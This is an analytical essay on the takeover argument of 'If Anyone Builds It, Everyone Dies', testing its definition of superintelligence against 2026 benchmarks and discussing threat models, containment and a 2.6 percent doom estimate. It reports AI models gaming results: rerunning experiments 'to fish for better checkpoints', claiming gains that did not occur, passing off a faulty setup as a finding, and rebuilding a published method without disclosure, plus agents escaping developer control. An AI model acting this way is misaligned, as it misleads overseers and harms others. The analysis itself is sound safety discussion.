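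An AI with alien wants might also be safe enough. Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make and can still be reliable enough for real use. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange motives would refrain from seizing power, but agrees that relying on this would be extremely dangerous.

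### From alien wants to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the next step almost too obvious to argue. They say that keeping a human population flourishing isn't the most efficient way to achieve alien goals, so a superintelligence with such goals would no more do it than people would make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Piper finds this convincing and mentions waste heat and the use of atmospheric oxygen as possible causes of death.

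An AI that met only the individual standard could outthink every engineer alive and still depend on millions of workers for electricity and chips. Killing them would then be self-defeating. To do without people, the AI would have to replace what humanity does collectively, including the physical work. The argument also requires the AI's wants to be large or open-ended, because an AI that wanted only to finish a modest task would have little reason to take over the planet's resources.

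The claim that ASI would win a conflict most clearly depends on the collective standard, because ASI would be fighting all of humanity, including its armies and institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. Piper accepts the point but prefers to compare ASI to a parent. A five-year-old can't hide the theft of a tube of superglue because the child doesn't know which clues an adult will notice, and human plans to contain a superintelligence might have similar flaws.

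Both comparisons assume a very large gap. In a comment replying to Harms, Collier says there may be a wide range in which AI exceeds human experts but still couldn't take over alone. Biologists have told her that the kind of bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow real-world experiments. The outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

The book's most detailed support for the takeover is a three-chapter fictional story about an AI named Sable. Such a scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent and which assumptions it doesn't need. Harms says the authors deliberately let Sable take over before any intelligence explosion to make clear that their case doesn't require one.

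A scenario can't show that its events are likely, because its authors decide whether each obstacle stops the AI. Kraus points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. By the summer of 2026, real researchers were already running simulations, like those of Lynch and colleagues, to look for misbehavior. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as one of many that "all lead to the same place". Their critics dispute this claim about the other stories, which Sable's story alone can't prove.

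### One try

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive a failed attempt to align a superintelligence. Methods developed on weaker AI would therefore have to work the first time they were used on AI capable of defeating humanity. They compare the problem to space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch, to nuclear reactors, where a reaction can accelerate faster than operators can respond, and to computer security, where attackers search for any weakness the defenders missed.

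Collier argues that this requires a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, and that the book gives the idea only two sentences. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from each generation before building the next. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Harms defends Yudkowsky by comparing ASI to an asteroid heading for Earth. Earlier space missions would teach people a lot about deflecting it, but people would still have only one chance to do so. Collier has since narrowed the objection to say that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between earlier systems and the first dangerous one, though not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

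Harms is right that there must be a first AI capable of winning, however slowly it arrives. It is harder to say whether lessons from earlier systems would apply to it. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp boundary between AI that is safe to study and AI past the point of no return. Barnett and colleagues make the same objection using the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. AI systems might spend years in that middle range, making mistakes that people could correct.

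Harms suggests one way a break could occur without a jump in ability. An AI that can't win has no reason to try, so the first that can win might also be the first to scheme seriously. That is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it doesn't show that lessons from earlier AIs must fail. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show this to predict extinction with confidence.

### How one critic reaches 2.6 percent

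One critic of the book, who also considers the danger dire, puts the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. The estimate multiplies five chances, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed:

- 90 percent that people build superintelligent agents
- 30 percent that current training would leave them catastrophically misaligned
- 30 percent that better alignment methods also fail
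- 40 percent that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss
- 80 percent that the AI is then able to take over

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026. Even if each chance were 90 percent, their product would be 59 percent, so anyone nearly certain of doom has to be nearly certain of every step.

The low total depends heavily on treating current training and better methods as separate chances to solve alignment. But if current training fails, that suggests alignment is hard, so better methods look less likely to succeed. Raising their chance of failure from 30 to 60 percent would double the total from 2.6 to 5.2 percent.

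The 2.6 percent is also an answer to a different question from the book's. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what happens if someone builds ASI with roughly current methods. That rules out the possibility that nobody builds it, and arguably also the possibilities that better methods arrive or that people stop after a near miss. This leaves the 30 percent for misalignment and the 80 percent for a successful takeover, which multiply to 24 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both numbers close to 100.

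## Testing the definition against AI systems of 2026

The best public AI models of late 2026 do not meet the book's definition of ASI. They beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but they produce graphics and research plans that a small research group would send back for revision. Judging how far short they fall is much harder, because nobody has a list of all mental tasks.

### Counting tasks

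In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that skills are too varied for anyone to rank minds. They imagine a composer whose sister writes better novels, and grant that neither is obviously smarter. But if the sister is better at two thousand things and the composer at one, they think it is "a little silly" to insist that the two are equally smart.

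That works for lopsided cases, though a determined composer could also get to two thousand by listing string quartets, fugues and film scores separately.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no neutral count exists. (This is Kendra Chilson, not the Neil Chilson who reviewed the book for Reason.) They build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI advances along a single path from narrow skills through human level to superintelligence. Someone could sort mental work into types, give each type a weight and combine an AI's scores into one number, such as 3.56, but another equally reasonable set of weights would give a very different number.

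The book's definition partly escapes this objection, because an AI that beat every human at every task would come out ahead under any weighting. But the definition includes the word "almost", so the weights still matter. Suppose an AI loses to people at three types of task out of a hundred. With equal weights, it leads on 97 percent of mental work. If the three are running a long project, judging other people's work and noticing its own mistakes, however, someone could reasonably give them a third of the total weight. The AI would then lead on only 67 percent, which is not "almost every".

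Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that it is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes capable of both a superhuman insight and an absurd error within the same domain. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines and brains have different architectures. If so, AI may never exceed people at every task, and whether ASI ever arrives depends on how many exceptions the word "almost" in the definition allows.

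They advise against treating one brilliant score as proof of general ability, or one bizarre failure as disproof, since optical illusions don't disprove it in people. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree. In the supplement's answer, they say they need only see that AI will eventually surpass people at "skills of immense practical importance". Giving those skills more weight is sensible, but it makes this a different test from the one on page 4.

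### Results above nearly all humans

No test compares an AI with every human. Each uses a narrower yardstick, which limits what the result can show.

| Test | Yardstick | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | an answer key | 97.6 percent correct |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar environments) | a human baseline for efficiency | ahead on 96 percent of levels |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | one paid professional's work | as good or better on 15.8 percent |
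| Epoch AI's own work | the standard for its employees | no task passed |
| InnovationEval (AI research) | one published training method | 15 percent of its gain, by a model that hadn't seen it |

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 when the model launched in September 2026. The problems come from many branches of research mathematics, and a specialist in one branch would struggle with most of the others, so almost certainly no one person could score as high.

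A benchmark with an answer key can't test the collective standard, though. People had to be able to solve the problems to write the key, so humanity's score is effectively 100 percent. Only open problems can show an AI doing something that people together had not done. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and which the book's fictional AI, Sable, could also prove. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds two open problems in theoretical physics that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved. These results go beyond what humanity had achieved by itself, but they cover only a few tasks, and people contributed to the Riemann proof.

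The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by generality, because it puts a model in environments it has never seen and measures how efficiently it learns to handle them. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of levels. He describes this as effectively matching human performance, which is a lower bar than exceeding every human.

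Rapid improvement can also make AI systems seem more capable than they are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs. But the models were playing at base difficulty, and expert players test themselves on much harder settings.

The leading models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Someone who cared only about software engineering would therefore rank Fable first, which illustrates Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weights. The book's definition also leaves unclear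 whether a company that sent each task to whichever model did it best would have one AI or several.

Some people already use the word AGI for these systems. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". A system could fit either description and still fall well short of ASI.

### Results below professional standards

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against the requirements they set for employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

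The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round of tests on newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's combined index.

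The standard for an Epoch employee is far lower than the book's. "Every human" includes the best graphic designer alive, so an AI whose graphic a competent employer would reject has not exceeded everyone at graphic design. This reasoning is enough to show that AI falls short of the book's standard on the tasks Epoch tested. But the test doesn't show what proportion of all mental tasks AI would fail. Eleven tasks from one organization are a tiny sample, and Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on its first try. If Epoch keeps doing this, its list will always consist of tasks AI can't do, even if few remain.

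The average scores are also a poor guide to how close AI is to passing. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65 percent of the time. It will meet all ten in about one of every 74 attempts. At 82 percent, that rises to about one in seven, and at 95 percent, to about three in five. Real requirements aren't independent, but models could still go from passing almost no tasks to passing most of them after gains in average score that look modest.

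The Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 does at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects. The book's standard requires an AI to exceed every human, which is harder than matching one professional, so Fable 5 could meet it on at most 15.8 percent of these projects. That is far from "almost every", at least for this kind of work. But Fable 5 is older than the models Epoch tested, and the best agent scored only 2.5 percent when the index first came out.

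*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark covering eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scores 12 percent. That score shows the test is hard for AI, but the benchmark has no scores from human experts, so it can't show whether AI is better or worse than they are.

### Inventing a training method

Yudkowsky and Soares list self-improvement among an ASI's abilities, so Epoch's InnovationEval, a test of AI research, is relevant to their definition even though it has only one task. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which an AI teaches itself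 from its earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but the figure fell to 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The full report, Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers its title question with one word, "No".

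The researchers chose a published method that worked. That is a reasonable standard, if anything a lenient one, because the book compares AI with the best human at each task. The test would be unfair as a comparison with ordinary researchers, since most human attempts to invent a method presumably fail. Its main weakness is that one invention can't represent all of AI research.

Lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, appeared to have memorized the human paper, but neither fully matched its results. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

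Other evaluators see faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report in November titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If that continues, an AI could come close to the book's threshold before any test could show it.

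MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI "more capable than any human" within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it took two decades. The public record as of December 2026 is consistent with that loose forecast but confirms little of it. The record fits less well with MIRI's expectation that AI will pass quickly through the human range, because AI has done so one skill at a time, with mathematics early. Under the definition's "almost every" clause, the date of ASI depends on the last skills to pass through that range.

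### The authors a year later

On 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien posted a review of the year titled *One Year Closer*. They describe the rise of AI agents that can automate software tasks lasting hours. They also say that Anthropic's Mythos model can hack as well as nation-states can, and recount how, over the summer, AI agents escaped their developers' control and attacked other companies.

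None of this required an AI that met the book's definition. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares later said the episode gave him hope, because it showed parts of his case in public without any known lasting harm. He also said that a real escaped AI would probably move faster than the one in the book's story, and that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left.

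The agents misbehaved roughly as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted, but they caused no lasting harm. This puts them in the middle range that Collier describes, where AI can do damage and people can still recover from it.

### Which level is dangerous

People who share the authors' fears disagree about whether an AI would be lethal as soon as it outperformed every individual human. Some think it might not be, because it could still depend on people and whole organizations could be working to contain it. On this view, the book's title is true only of an AI that is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity, or of one that could take people by surprise and make itself that smart.

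If nobody could control an AI, the only safe course would be not to build it. But people might still be able to contain an AI that could only design an uncontrollable successor, by denying it the computing power to train that successor.

Owen and Bye's results suggest that AI isn't close to designing its successors. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #193* that Anthropic has warned investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Both can be right, because Epoch tested whether a model could make a discovery from start to finish by itself, while AI can also speed up research by doing parts of the work for human researchers. A company with that kind of help could build much stronger systems without first having a model that could invent a training method alone.

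How dangerous an AI is also depends on the world's defenses. In a real emergency, people would have less time than the collective standard allows them and would probably disagree about what to do. If they could organize only a tenth of their capacity, an AI would have to beat only that tenth. Better computer security or closer monitoring of data centers would raise the ability an AI needed. A definition based only on the AI's ability therefore can't mark the point at which it could take over.

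An AI would not need to be good at almost everything to do great damage. Dictators have taken over countries by being unusually good at persuasion and timing, without also being the best at unrelated skills such as topology. An AI with superhuman skill at hacking and persuasion might do great damage even if it still designed cluttered graphics. Many moderately superhuman AIs might also gain power gradually by being useful, even if no single one posed much of a threat.

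Yet some of the weaknesses that AI models showed in Epoch's tests would matter in a takeover. That would be a long, open-ended project in which the AI had to notice its own errors, and a model that mistakes the result of a faulty setup for a discovery would be bad at that. The uneven abilities of AI systems in 2026 are reassuring only while those systems have weaknesses of this kind.

The choice of threshold changes what a forecast means. In a Defense One report, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), experts say that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calls for a pause, according to a summary of his views in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano's warning could come true even if no AI exceeds every human at almost every mental task.
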